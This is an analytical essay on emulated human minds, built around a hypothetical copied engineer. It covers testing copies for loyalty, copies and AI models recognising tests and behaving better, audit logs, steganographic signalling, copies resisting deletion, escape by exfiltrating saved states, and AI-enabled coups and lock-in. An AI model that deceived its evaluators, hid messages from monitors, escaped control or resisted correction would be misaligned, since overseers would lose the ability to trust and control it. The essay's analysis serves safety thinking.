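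Even with all these results, the company would for now have no agreed standard for deciding whether the copy had passed, so if it declared the copy faithful, it would be relying on tests it had chosen itself. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standardised evaluation as one of the field's three main challenges. They want tests to cover behaviour in a simulated body and responses to controlled interference, such as switching particular neurons on or off, as well as predictions of brain activity. A summary of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), compares 12 landmark simulations and finds strong modelling of connections but limited checking of behaviour. Linssen and Koene say that no standard set of tests exists for people either, and that passing even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient.

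### What does she want?

A faithful copy would have Halloran's motives, but nobody knew all of them, and her record doesn't show how she would act with the power her copies might have. Shulman proposes putting copies from one saved state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly. Since the copies start with the same loyalties, what the company learns from a few should apply to the rest.

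Testers could stage a situation in which a copy finds an unlocked account that would let her send her own saved state to a computer outside the company. They could watch her for an hour, then start a new copy who knows nothing about the test and repeat it with one detail changed, such as having her manager insult her first. A human engineer would be suspicious after the first test, so an employer would get only one useful result from her.

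Suppose the company runs 1,000 independent situations and the copy behaves well in all of them. If her true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest failure rate that the company can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$

So a perfect score still allows a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The table shows how this limit changes with the number of tests, and uses the earlier estimate of $8,000 for an hour of a copy's work.

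| One-hour tests, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | $800,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | $8 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | $80 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | $24 billion |

These figures assume that the situations are independent and resemble the ones she will meet at work. If the testers had only 50 distinct ideas and wrote 20 versions of each, they might have learned little more than they would have from 50 tests. A failure rate of nearly 6 per cent would then be plausible.

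A thousand copies of Halloran may also fail all at once, because they share her weaknesses. A trick that fools one human engineer in a thousand usually won't fool most of the others, but a message that would persuade one copy to hand over the company's passwords would probably persuade nearly every copy who received it. An outsider who had stolen the saved state could search for such a message by the company's own method, trying one after another on fresh copies.

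Staged tests also work only if the copy doesn't know they are staged. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported that advanced language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they can. A copy of Halloran would have good reason to suspect a test, because she would remember signing the contract, understand large computer systems, and expect any company with a saved state to run tests on it. If she recognised 900 of the 1,000 situations as tests and behaved well in them for that reason, only the other 100 would be informative. Her failure rate could then plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, rather than 0.3 per cent, and the company wouldn't know which 100 situations were the informative ones.

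Restarting limits what she can learn about the tests, since no copy remembers what earlier copies went through. A copy at work might also behave well because any temptation could be a test. But this deterrent stops working once she has proof that a situation is real, or enough control that being caught no longer matters. Testers can fake an unlocked account fairly easily, but they would have to simulate the company and everyone it deals with to find out how she would behave after a year in charge of its research. A year of her time would cost at least $70 million for each copy.

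If a copy were hiding something, recording every neuron while she decided what to do might help the company find out. But Linssen and Koene say that researchers currently can't, in general, read meaning from patterns of spikes. The company might therefore have a complete record of Halloran's copy planning a theft and not recognise the plan.

Saved states would make it easier to learn to read the recordings. Engineers could ask fresh copies a question, instruct half of them to lie, and look for a difference in their neural activity. Two thousand one-minute trials would cost less than $300,000. But lying on request may look different in the brain from lying to protect oneself. Copies who chose to lie in staged situations would provide better examples, so the method would be weakest for a copy who lied only when she was sure nobody was testing her.

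### Is she still the copy the company approved?

The saved state that the company approves is a file, and engineers can already check whether a file has changed by computing its cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, which is a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the company computes the fingerprint again before each start and it matches, the file is the one it approved.

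The fingerprint would also have to cover the emulation software and its settings. Linssen and Koene point out that an operator could replace every neuron of one type with a different version while the emulation was running. A copy started from the approved file would not be the approved worker if somebody had changed how her neurons responded to dopamine.

Once a copy starts work, her state changes thousands of times a second and the fingerprint never matches again. A mismatch can't show whether the changes come from learning, value drift or tampering. The company would need a log of everything that reached the copy's senses, every random number the software used and every change an engineer made. If each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones. An auditor who holds a separate record of the latest entry's fingerprint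 could detect the change.

An auditor could also restart the emulation from the approved state, feed it the logged inputs and check whether it reaches the recorded final state. This works only if the computer does exactly the same arithmetic both times. Large parallel computers often don't, because they may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. In a brain model, even a tiny difference could grow. Engineers can enforce a fixed order, though this may slow the emulation down.

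Replaying an hour of work costs about as much as the original hour, so the auditor would check a sample. If somebody had tampered with 1 per cent of the hours, replaying 300 randomly chosen hours would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them and would cost $2.4 million. The log would also have to be kept where the copies couldn't reach it. This is a particular problem with Halloran, who specialises in the kind of software that would run the log.

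A log can show that ordinary experience changed a copy, but not whether the change was for the worse. Shulman's solution is to give each copy little time to change. If the copies accept this, the company deletes each one after a short period of work and starts another from the approved state.

A reset also erases what the copy has learned, and research depends heavily on such learning. Suppose the company resets a copy at the end of every 40-hour week and lets her leave notes for her successor. If each week of the project adds an hour's reading, then after 20 weeks each new copy spends half her time catching up, and after 40 weeks she spends all of it. The notes can also carry drift past the reset. A copy who had come to resent the company could write notes that persuaded her successors to resent it too, so somebody would have to check the notes as well as the copies.

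In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that using only brief copies of a single version could greatly reduce innovation. Copies given different tasks adapt to them in ways that may be hard to merge, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also thinks detecting and removing differences in values could take considerable resources.

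A compromise would be to let copies learn for a month, then test them and approve new saved states. If the company kept 100 specialists and gave each one 1,000 one-hour tests a month, testing would cost $9.6 billion a year. This would add less than 3 per cent to the cost of running 1,000 copies, which is about $350 billion, so by these figures the cost of repeated testing is not the main obstacle.

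Gradual change is harder to deal with. Suppose the first approved copy reports 90 per cent of her mistakes, and each new version reports one percentage point less than the last. A test with 1,000 opportunities to report a mistake measures the rate to within about two points, so comparing each version with the previous one would usually miss the change. After 20 new versions, she would report only 70 per cent. The company should therefore compare every new version with the first approved one. Even then, it would have to decide which differences to accept, since a copy who has spent years studying chips ought to have changed her mind about some things.

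### Inspectors from both sides

A regulator or a rival might not believe the company's own tests, no matter who commissioned them. Shulman has a proposal for parties that distrust each other. He gives the example of two countries, each governed by copies from a different superorganism, that want a treaty restricting dangerous technology. Each needs to inspect the other but fears that the inspectors will also spy.

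He suggests joint inspection teams containing copies from both sides. The inspectors run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and they can all examine the team's sensor input. Each inspector has a separate way of alerting the outside world to a violation. Apart from these alerts, the team can send only short, public messages, so that nobody can hide coded information in them. The inspectors also return regularly to their saved states, which erases any military secrets they have seen.

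This arrangement would let each side rely mainly on its own inspectors. It would also make resets more useful than they are in research, because an inspector is supposed to forget most of what she sees. If two inspectors copied from different people each had a 10 per cent chance of missing a violation, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it 1 per cent of the time. Two copies of Halloran would tend to miss the same violations, so the second would add much less. A regulator wanting an independent check on Halloran's company would need an emulation of someone else, which would require another destructive scan.

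The proposal also assumes that each side already knows what its own copies want, which staged testing only partly establishes. Publishing the program's code lets everyone read it, but somebody still has to verify that the machines are running that code and that the sensors are showing the inspectors the real world. The inspectors must also have access to every site, because even an honest team would find nothing if the other side kept its forbidden research in a building the team didn't know about.

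Even short messages could carry hidden information. An inspector who could choose between two equally innocent wordings each day could send 365 yes-or-no signals in a year, enough for about 70 letters of text. Regular resets would make this difficult, because she would forget what she had already sent. A single day's message could still reveal something important if she and the recipient had agreed on its meaning before the inspection began.

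### Testing someone who may be a person

All these checks treat the copy as something the company may deceive, examine and delete. Whether it may do so depends partly on whether she is a person, and there is no agreed way to find out. Linssen and Koene report that people disagree about which mental capacity gives a being moral status, with suggestions including consciousness, a concept of oneself and the ability to act on one's own motives. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that an emulation of a human brain might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one might not be the same person as the original. The second possibility wouldn't help the company much, because a conscious copy who isn't Halloran would be a different person who never signed Halloran's contract.

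People also disagree about whether deleting a copy kills someone. On one view, which Shulman takes from Hanson, deleting a copy and starting another from the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people in the hope of reviving them later, notes that some supporters of emulation instead believe that every copy is a distinct person from the moment it splits off, and that ending it is death. If the company ran three million one-hour tests to show that Halloran was safe, she would lose about 340 years of experience on the first view, while on the second the company would have killed three million people.

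Some of the most useful tests would also be the cruellest. To learn whether a copy of Halloran would betray the company under threat, testers would have to threaten her convincingly, perhaps hundreds of times. Halloran could agree to staged situations before she was copied, and every copy would remember agreeing. But a frightened copy might change her mind, and if testers let her leave whenever she asked, they would lose the results they most wanted. If the company allowed only tests that a human volunteer would accept, it would know least about how the copies behaved under extreme pressure.

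Reading her neurons could also violate her privacy. Linssen and Koene warn that outsiders could get at an emulated person's memories and experiences comparatively easily, because all her brain activity would be available to them. If engineers learned to decode it, a search for disloyalty could also expose details of her marriage, her illness and secrets told to her by friends who had no say in the contract.

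The company would also have to decide what to do with failed copies. An early attempt might produce someone who remembers being Halloran but has seizures or can't form new memories. She would fail the fidelity tests. If she is a person, the company would have badly injured her, but it would still have a strong commercial reason to delete her and try again.

The company could store the tested copies instead of deleting them, in case it later decided that they were people. It might not need to store each one in full, because it could use the original saved state and a complete log to restore a copy to the moment her test ended. But it would have to rerun the test to do that, and if she is conscious, she would go through all of it again.

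## Would copies of one person act together?

Copies of Ruth Halloran would probably cooperate better than a thousand strangers, at least for the first few weeks. Whether they would die for one another is much less certain, and several of the company's plans depend on copies accepting deletion, including using rested copies for short jobs and resetting copies to counter drift.

Shulman argues that copies with this willingness would come to outnumber all others. He compares the process to the evolution of many-celled animals and insect colonies, in which selection favours cooperation more strongly when its benefits are larger. He thinks the benefits would be extremely large for emulations.

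### From willing workers to a majority

Copies would be more productive if they accepted deletion, because their employer could then give every short job to a fresh copy, test risky teaching methods or brain edits on thousands of others, and reuse the hardware afterwards. Copies who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

Competition then turns higher productivity into larger numbers. Suppose every group of copies spends all its earnings on hardware for more copies, and members of the superorganism earn a fraction $a$ more than independent copies do. If $S_n$ and $I_n$ are the numbers of each after $n$ rounds of spending, then

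$\dfrac{S_n}{I_n} = \dfrac{S_0}{I_0}\,(1+a)^n$

With an advantage of 10 per cent, a superorganism that starts with 1 per cent of all copies has a majority after 49 rounds and 99 per cent of them after 97. If its members are three times as productive, it has a majority after five rounds. Once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, the independent copies may not be able to afford to run.

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine a profession whose best worker is a tenth of a percentage point more effective than the next best and will let anyone copy her. Every employer might choose her, so this small difference in skill could lead to millions of copies of her and none of the other worker.

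Cooperation is most useful where nobody can enforce a contract. Suppose the company trains one copy in chip design for two years, then makes a hundred copies of her. Each of them could secretly sell a duplicate of herself to a rival. If many did, the price of a chip designer would fall to the cost of running one, and the company would never recover what it spent on her training. Patents and copyright might help, but Shulman expects the temptation to pirate workers to be greater than it has been for any software, because labour would be such a large part of a firm's costs. Members of a superorganism would limit their own numbers even without legal enforcement.

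A government could forbid all this, and *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on “The Crack of a Future Dawn”* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) discusses what that would take. Hanson argues that only severe limits on the number of copies of each person would prevent selection among them, and that keeping wages well above the cost of a copy would require population controls far stricter than China's at the time. Shulman adds that if economies were doubling every few weeks, a country with strict limits might quickly fall behind one without them. He concludes that superorganisms would predominate unless a "singleton" controlled selection everywhere. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no rival can challenge.

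The argument depends on copies being cheap, and if they cost $8,000 an hour, the competition would hardly begin. It also depends on short-lived copies being productive, which is doubtful for research.

Selection might also favour a different character. In the debate with Hughes, Hanson expects it to favour capable people who accept low wages and "value life even when life is hard". Such a person might still accept deletion if she wanted many copies of herself to exist and didn't mind how long each one lasted. But copies who each wanted a long life, however hard, could also survive on very low wages, and they might do better in research than short-lived copies.

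### Why would a copy accept deletion?

Suppose the company saves Halloran's state at nine in the morning, starts a copy from it, and deletes the copy at ten, after she has fixed a bug. The company can start another copy from the saved state, but nobody will remember that hour.

Whether the copy has died depends on what counts as survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called Relation R, are what matter in survival. Two stages of a life are connected when they have direct links, such as a memory of an earlier experience. They are continuous when a chain of strongly connected stages joins them, so a woman of 58 can be continuous with a child of eight whom she barely remembers. If Relation R is what matters, it shouldn't matter much whether the same brain or a computer maintains that relation. Hanson's *The Age of Em* predicts that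 emulations would think of a short-lived copy's end as forgetting rather than death.

In the simplest case, a teletransporter destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. Philosophers disagree about whether the traveller survives. The PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers this question in 2009 and 2020, and in 2020 it also asked about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation.

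| Question | Respondents | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter | 2020, comparable departments | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Teletransporter | 2020, all | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Emulation | 2020, all | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The 2020 survey covered many more departments, and its overall figures leave out people who skipped the question, so only the top two rows are directly comparable. Support for survival barely changed between those rows, but it is lower for emulation, the question closer to Halloran's case.

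Shulman takes the 2009 result as a sign that many people would adopt a broad view of survival, though he notes that it covers only an individual's "descendants" and not "siblings" copied from the same ancestor. The two cases are very different. The traveller expects someone to step out at the other end who remembers stepping in, but the copy who fixed the bug has no such successor. A closer comparison is a machine that builds the duplicate but fails to destroy the traveller, so an attendant asks her to step back in to be destroyed. She could refuse even if she believed that teletransportation is perfectly safe.

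The survey also asked for an opinion about a teletransporter that nobody had to enter, and the question was very short. Carroll (2009) points out in *Who Are You?* that the whole question was "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?"

Opinions about the self may be a poor guide to feelings about death. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared Americans, Indian Hindus, Bhutanese, lay Tibetans and Tibetan Buddhist monastics, whose tradition teaches that no lasting self exists. They asked 520 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they would be the same person in a week, a year and five years. Americans averaged 78.7 and the monastics 6.1. Of the monastics, 95 per cent said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with death. Yet they feared death more than any other group did, and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life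 so that somebody else could live longer.

The groups differed in many other ways, and believing that no self lasts is different from believing that one's copy will carry on. Still, Halloran's employer shouldn't assume, just because she agreed with Parfit in a casual conversation, that she would accept deletion.

Devotion to a cause might be more reliable, since it doesn't depend on any theory of identity. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects and commitments. If Halloran badly wanted a cure for the disease that killed her, a copy might accept being deleted for the sake of that cure, but perhaps not for a faster scheduler for the company's servers.

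The company could also try to condition its copies to be more loyal to one another, perhaps with the same methods that teach them chip design. Even a selfish Halloran might welcome this before she is copied. Suppose she knows she is about to become two people and cares equally about both. She would want each to give up $1,000 whenever that brought the other $1,500, since her successors would be better off overall. After the copying, a copy who cares only about herself would keep the $1,000, so Halloran has a reason to make her successors less selfish towards each other beforehand.

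Employers could also force copies to work. A 2016 post on Econlib, an economics website, argues that employers would choose docile people to copy. They could learn what a few dozen copies can do when their lives depend on it, then threaten the others with pain if they fall short. The post argues that there is little reason to fear an organised rebellion by such docile workers. However, copies who obey out of docility or fear have no shared aim, and they might just as readily obey a thief who stole a saved state. *The Age of Em* considers slavery possible but not very profitable, because wages would already be close to the cost of hardware.

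### A war that kills 90 per cent of the winners

Shulman uses an imaginary war to show how far self-sacrifice could change behaviour. Two powers have weapons of mass destruction. One consists of individuals who care about their own survival, and the other of superorganisms. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants.

Suppose an individual values her life in peacetime at 1, death at 0 and life after a victory at $v$. She has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the war, so she should favour an attack only if

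$0.1\,v > 1$

If a war would kill nine in ten people on her side, someone who cares only about her own life would gain from fighting only if victory made that life more than ten times as good. Members of a superorganism care instead about the group's aims, and they regard the deaths as no worse than routine deletion. They can replace the dead from saved states as soon as they have hardware to run them on. Recovering from a tenth of the old population takes about 3.3 doublings. If the economy doubled every month, which Hanson thinks possible, the victorious group would regain its former size in under four months and have no rival.

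The example depends on the saved states surviving. Let $q$ be the chance that retaliation destroys all of them, and let $V$ be the value of victory to the group, with peace again worth 1. Attacking makes sense only if

$(1-q)\,V > 1$

If victory doubles what the group can achieve, a chance of total loss above 50 per cent should deter it. If victory adds only a fifth, about 17 per cent is enough. A threat could therefore still deter a superorganism, but it would have to endanger the group's saved states, not just its members. Two superorganisms facing each other would each have reason to strike first, unless they could agree on inspections.

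The contrast with individuals is less sharp than it looks. Individuals with secure backups might also accept a 90 per cent casualty rate if they regarded a restored backup as themselves. Human leaders have also started wars while safe themselves, without asking everyone who might die. In his book, Hanson expects emulations to fear the destruction that war brings, even if they needn't fear death.

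### Hanson's reply

In his response on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that shared values are as easy to maintain or as useful as Shulman supposes. He reads Shulman as imagining a mind's values as a small file that can be copied into every part of a large system with very little effort. Hanson thinks values may be mixed up with everything else in a mind, so that adapting to a new job changes the values too. He therefore expects that keeping a thousand specialists loyal to one aim would take a lot of effort.

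He also appeals to history. Animals and human organisations share values most on small scales. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. If copying made agreement easier, he would expect somewhat larger groups, but he sees no reason to expect a worldwide one. Evolution and culture have already done much to make people loyal team members, and pushing minds further towards loyalty might make them less agile. Even copies with exactly the same aims could coordinate badly.

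Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would achieve most of what Shulman wants from self-sacrifice. Before being copied, a person could agree on her copy's behalf that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He points out that farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough. Copies would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among themselves would take few extra resources.

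This reply is good as long as a court can enforce the agreement. Somebody may have to delete a copy who has changed her mind, and Hanson concedes that there would be some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully. The reply is weaker for Shulman's two powers, because no court has authority over them. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would find it easier to agree. His later book predicts that emulations would trust their "clan", meaning all the copies of one person, more than people now trust their families or identical twins.

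### What copies might quarrel about

Different experiences would be enough to make copies disagree. A copy who has spent two years on chip design may think the next budget should go to chips, while one who has spent two years on software may think it should go to software. Each knows that the other reasons as she does, which should make her take the other's opinion seriously. But they may still disagree, because neither can convey two years of experience in a meeting.

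*The Age of Em* describes a way to settle such a dispute. Each side puts a short-lived copy into a sealed "safe". One copy explains everything she knows, including secrets, and only the other copy's yes or no leaves the safe. The listener's side can therefore learn whether she would be persuaded without learning the secrets. This works when the disagreement is about facts, but it wouldn't help if two years among chip designers had changed what one side wanted.

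The original's property would cause another kind of quarrel, since every copy remembers earning it. If Halloran left $1 million to a thousand copies, an equal division would give each of them $1,000, but it would also reward copying. If one copy made 999 more of herself before the division, she and her new copies would hold just over half of the claims. The copies could prevent this by making each new copy share her parent's portion, but then a copy would get poorer each time she was copied.

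Relationships are harder to divide. Halloran could decide in advance to hold a lottery for which copy would be allowed to approach her husband. Every copy would remember thinking this was fair, but the 999 that lost would miss him as much as the winner did.

Self-interest can divide copies even if they haven't diverged at all. Two copies may both want to survive, but each wants her own survival, so they will be in conflict if the company has hardware for only one.

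Similarity can also help them to cooperate. Suppose two copies decide separately whether to share a bonus or grab it. If both share, each gets $3,000, and if both grab, each gets $1,000. If only one grabs, she gets $5,000 and the other gets nothing. Grabbing pays better whatever the other copy does. But if the other is likely to make the same choice, with probability $p$, a copy might compare her expected payments:

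- sharing: $3{,}000\,p$
- grabbing: $1{,}000\,p + 5{,}000\,(1-p)$

Sharing is the better choice when $p$ is above $5/7$, or about 71 per cent. Copies who split an hour ago might easily exceed that threshold, but this reason to cooperate would weaken as they diverged, and after ten years $p$ might no longer be high enough.

Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. A similar issue arises in Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the player's choice. In the 2020 survey, 31 per cent gave the answer corresponding to sharing and 39 per cent the answer corresponding to grabbing. The reasoning fails when one copy faces deletion and the other doesn't, because they no longer face the same choice.

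### Could the copies merge?

Copies who shared all their memories would have fewer reasons to disagree. Sotala and Valpola consider connecting minds so closely that each can consciously recall whatever the others can. They call the result a coalesced mind. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them, each half seems to have its own knowledge and preferences. Sotala and Valpola propose joining separate minds by adding connections between them. A new connection between two emulations on the same computer might be no different in kind from a connection within one of them.

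Even with shared memories of the past, each copy in a large group may do less than her share and hope that the others will make up for it, and nobody can be sure who is sincere. Merging would address this problem because two minds that merged could prove to each other that they were committed to the same goal.

The connected brains would have to learn to interpret each other's signals. Sotala and Valpola expect a living brain to take at least days, and more likely months or years, to learn this with an artificial extension. They also suggest letting several trains of thought change a common set of synapses, so that each remembers what the others learn. That could avoid having to combine two copies who have already spent a year apart, but nobody has shown that a brain would stay sane this way.

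Merged minds might also discover that they had never wanted quite the same thing. Sotala and Valpola give the example of two communists, one of whom turns out to be a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Two copies of Halloran might both want to finish her project but disagree about when it was finished. An enemy could also send in a deliberately flawed mind to damage the rest. And merging offers nothing to a copy who objects to losing her separate identity, which is also a likely reason for her to refuse deletion. Competition could again favour people who don't mind losing their separate identity.

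### What an experiment could settle

The company could test whether copies object to deletion by starting a thousand from one saved state, telling them truthfully that they are due to be deleted in an hour, and offering to store any who object. The proportion who asked for storage would be much better evidence than a survey of philosophers, although some copies might hide their objections for fear of what the company would do.

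It could also measure how quickly cooperation declines. Pairs of copies could work on different projects for a day, a week or a month and then play the sharing game for stakes they cared about. A hundred pairs working 40 hours each would cost $64 million. Another test would take copies with opposite opinions about the budget and give them all of each other's notes to see whether they came to agree. If they did, their disagreement was about facts, but if they understood each other perfectly and still disagreed, their values had probably changed.

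None of this would settle whether a copy survives deletion. Anyone who steps out of a teletransporter remembers stepping in, so her feeling that she survived isn't evidence for either side of the dispute. An experiment also couldn't determine who deserves Halloran's house.

The results would also apply mainly to Halloran. If she would give up her life for a stranger, her copies might well do the same for one another, and if she was possessive about her work, a thousand copies might each want the credit. The company could then emulate somebody else, but it would need an excellent engineer who was also unusually calm about dying. It could ask candidates about both before scanning them, but only their copies' behavior could show whether the answer about dying was accurate.

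## Who would control the copies, and what could they control?

At first the employer would control the copies of Ruth Halloran, because it would hold the saved states and pay for the machines. It could lose that control once the copies ran its security. Halloran's heirs, the copies themselves and the state would each have a claim. Anyone who gained control of all the copies might be able to take over much more than one company.

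### What each claimant holds

If copies went on strike, the employer could shut them down and restart them from a state it had saved before the grievance arose. It has no such power over human employees, so it has to negotiate when they strike.

The company would have less control over the hardware. By the estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a thousand copies would need about half the world's AI computing power, so the company would almost certainly rent most of its chips, and the chips' owners could switch the copies off.

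"The employer" also means several people who may disagree. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that workers in a company run entirely by AI would stop pursuing their own aims at the company's expense. But he thinks the same problem would get worse between the AI workers and the shareholders, who would know no more about the company than they do now. That seems likely for copies of Halloran too. If they ran at five times human speed, directors who met monthly would be supervising people who had lived through five months since the last meeting.

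Halloran's heirs have very little control over the copies. Her bargaining power was greatest just before the scan, when she could still refuse. She could have limited the number of copies, ruled out military work, or given her husband the right to inspect the company's records. Now that she is dead, he might never learn if the company broke its promises. His one unusual advantage is that every copy remembers marrying him. A message from him could influence a thousand workers at once, so the company might try to keep him away from them. If engineers found a way to scan a living brain without harming it, the person scanned would be in a much stronger position, since she could testify about what she had agreed to or let a rival company scan her too.

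After a few years of running the research, the copies may be the only ones who understand it. But the company can always reload them, so they gain more power than the company only if they control the machines that do the reloading. Escaping would be hard at today's prices, because a copy who sent her saved state to another country would need about 20,000 chips there to run it.

The state has courts, police and the power to tax, and it can seize a data centre. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate*, Hughes wants governments to use these powers to slow any very rapid transition and guarantee everyone a basic income. Hanson would rather tax copies than forbid them, and give the money to those who lose out. He also asks which people Hughes would take from, since a person may be biological or uploaded, rich or poor, and copied many times or only a few, which makes eight classes. If someone has a million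 copies, each may be very poor, yet together they may be the richest group in the country. Similarly, a thousand copies of Halloran could each have almost no power but together control something the state can't do without.

### From the first copy to the security system

Suppose the company has 100 researchers, and 30 security staff who manage its passwords, logs and locks. In the first year it runs one copy of Halloran, which reports to her old manager. Dozens of people can stop the copy, and the company loses little if they do.

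In the second year, the company starts a thousand copies of the emulated employee and gives them the research. Most of the human researchers leave, and soon nobody outside the group can follow the code in detail. The chief executive can still shut the copies down, but that would also stop the research.

In the third year the company has a break-in. Human guards respond too slowly to attacks by software, whereas the copies think five times faster and already know the systems. The company gives the copies the passwords, the logs and the program that decides who may start or delete a copy, and has two human security officers left.

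The chief executive wants a second group of copies that works for him alone, without the directors knowing, and he now needs only Halloran to get it. A few years earlier, he would have needed engineers to set up the machines, an accountant to disguise the bill and security staff to keep quiet, and any of them could have told a director.

If he can still reload her, her refusal may not stop him. A human officer who refuses an illegal order remains a witness, and her boss can't make her forget it. A copy who refuses can be gone in a minute, and the next one has never heard of the order. Suppose she would refuse 95 per cent of the time, and he tries a different story on each new copy. The chance that at least one of 50 agrees is

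$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$

Fifty one-hour attempts would cost $400,000 at the earlier estimate of $8,000 an hour. He could then save the copy who agreed and staff the whole security department with copies of her.

If the copies control the reloading, he can't do this. They can refuse, report him, or keep control for themselves. So the outcome depends more on who can use Halloran's saved state without anyone's permission than on who owns it.

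### Why rulers have needed willing people

No ruler has ever governed alone. A dictator needs soldiers to fire on crowds, clerks to keep records and police to make arrests, and each of them can refuse, desert or warn somebody. If a plot needs $N$ people to keep quiet, and each does so independently with probability $p$, it stays secret with probability

$P = p^N$

If 30 security staff are each 90 per cent likely to keep quiet and decide independently, the chance that they all stay silent is about 4 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for 30 copies of Halloran who all react alike. The first figure is probably too low, because real people watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning. Copies who have spent months apart won't react exactly alike either, but the difference between the two groups would still be large.

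According to Shulman, a government could copy one saved state of an emulation billions of times to staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", and reset the copies regularly to prevent drift. It might even have enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a similar argument about advanced AI in general. It describes three ways a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to him. The head of an AI project could build secretly loyal systems that pass the army's security tests and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and break into computers better than anyone else.

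All three would be possible with copies of a person. Hidden loyalty is perhaps the most worrying for a government that hires copies of Halloran to protect its networks. Even without secret instructions, those copies may care more about the thousand other copies at her old company than about the government. Because copies inherit the original person's loyalties, a plotter would have to find a suitable person or select one by trial and error, as the chief executive did.

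For now, copies would need too many AI chips for anyone to staff a police force with them. The world's stock of AI chips, equivalent to about 40 million H100s, could run 2,000 copies. Even if each ran at five times human speed and watched five residents, they could cover only a town of 10,000. If a copy needed just 15 chips, and memory also became much cheaper, the same stock could run about 2.7 million copies, more than the number of soldiers in most armies. They would still need robots or remotely operated weapons to do a soldier's job.

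A small group of copies could matter much sooner. Thirty security officers would be enough to take over Halloran's company, and a few hundred people in the right jobs might be able to cut off a capital's communications.

Seizing power this way would also be risky. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a person who uses AI to take over has to trust it, because he can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. An attempted coup would therefore make it much easier for AI with other aims to take power for itself. Copies of Halloran would have the same opportunity once the chief executive had dismissed his last human guards. If he had chosen the one copy in 20 who would help him deceive the directors, she might deceive him too.

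### Could one person's values last for ever?

Dictatorships have often changed when the dictator died, because his successor wanted something different or the officials had stopped believing in the cause. An emulation's saved state doesn't age, and every new copy made from it would start with the same opinions.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values without error, and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years or longer. Like the argument about coups, this concerns advanced AI in general. Even if it is feasible, someone would still have to want to do it and defeat everyone who opposed it.

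Halloran's saved state could be one way to preserve values that are too complicated to write down. A government could store it in many places and replace any damaged file with a good one. Five hundred years later, officials who weren't sure whether she would approve of a new law could start a copy and ask her.

A copy of the founder started from a 500-year-old file would know nothing about the years since, so officials would have to explain them to her. Their explanation could influence her answer, perhaps without their meaning it to. They could also start several copies, give each a different explanation, and keep the answer they liked best. Even a perfectly preserved file may therefore be a weaker guarantee of the founder's lasting rule than it seems. Fresh copies would resist drift best in jobs that hardly change, such as guarding a building or checking that nobody has altered a record.

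Shulman notes that such a regime could use the same methods to enforce a liberal democratic constitution, ban weapons of mass destruction, or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He also thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form. That would reduce the danger of ruthless competition between emulations but increase the risk that one set of bad values would govern everybody.

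There is little evidence about how stable any of this would be. Holden Karnofsky's argument that this may be the most important century relies partly on lasting lock-in, which he lists among the argument's weakest points. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it.

### Would rivals keep power divided?

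A critic could reply that Halloran's company would compete with others that had emulations of other people, or de novo AI that did the same work for less. Customers could change suppliers, and courts could enforce contracts and break up monopolies. Hanson's doubts about a worldwide superorganism, from his reply on Overcoming Bias, also apply to a worldwide company.

Patel asks whether the first fully automated firm would take over the whole economy. Firms exist partly because organising work inside a company costs less than buying it piece by piece from outsiders. If copying made internal work very cheap, firms would grow. But he thinks a company still needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are good, and one that grew too large might lose track of what its customers wanted. A company run by a thousand people with the same opinions seems especially likely to make this mistake.

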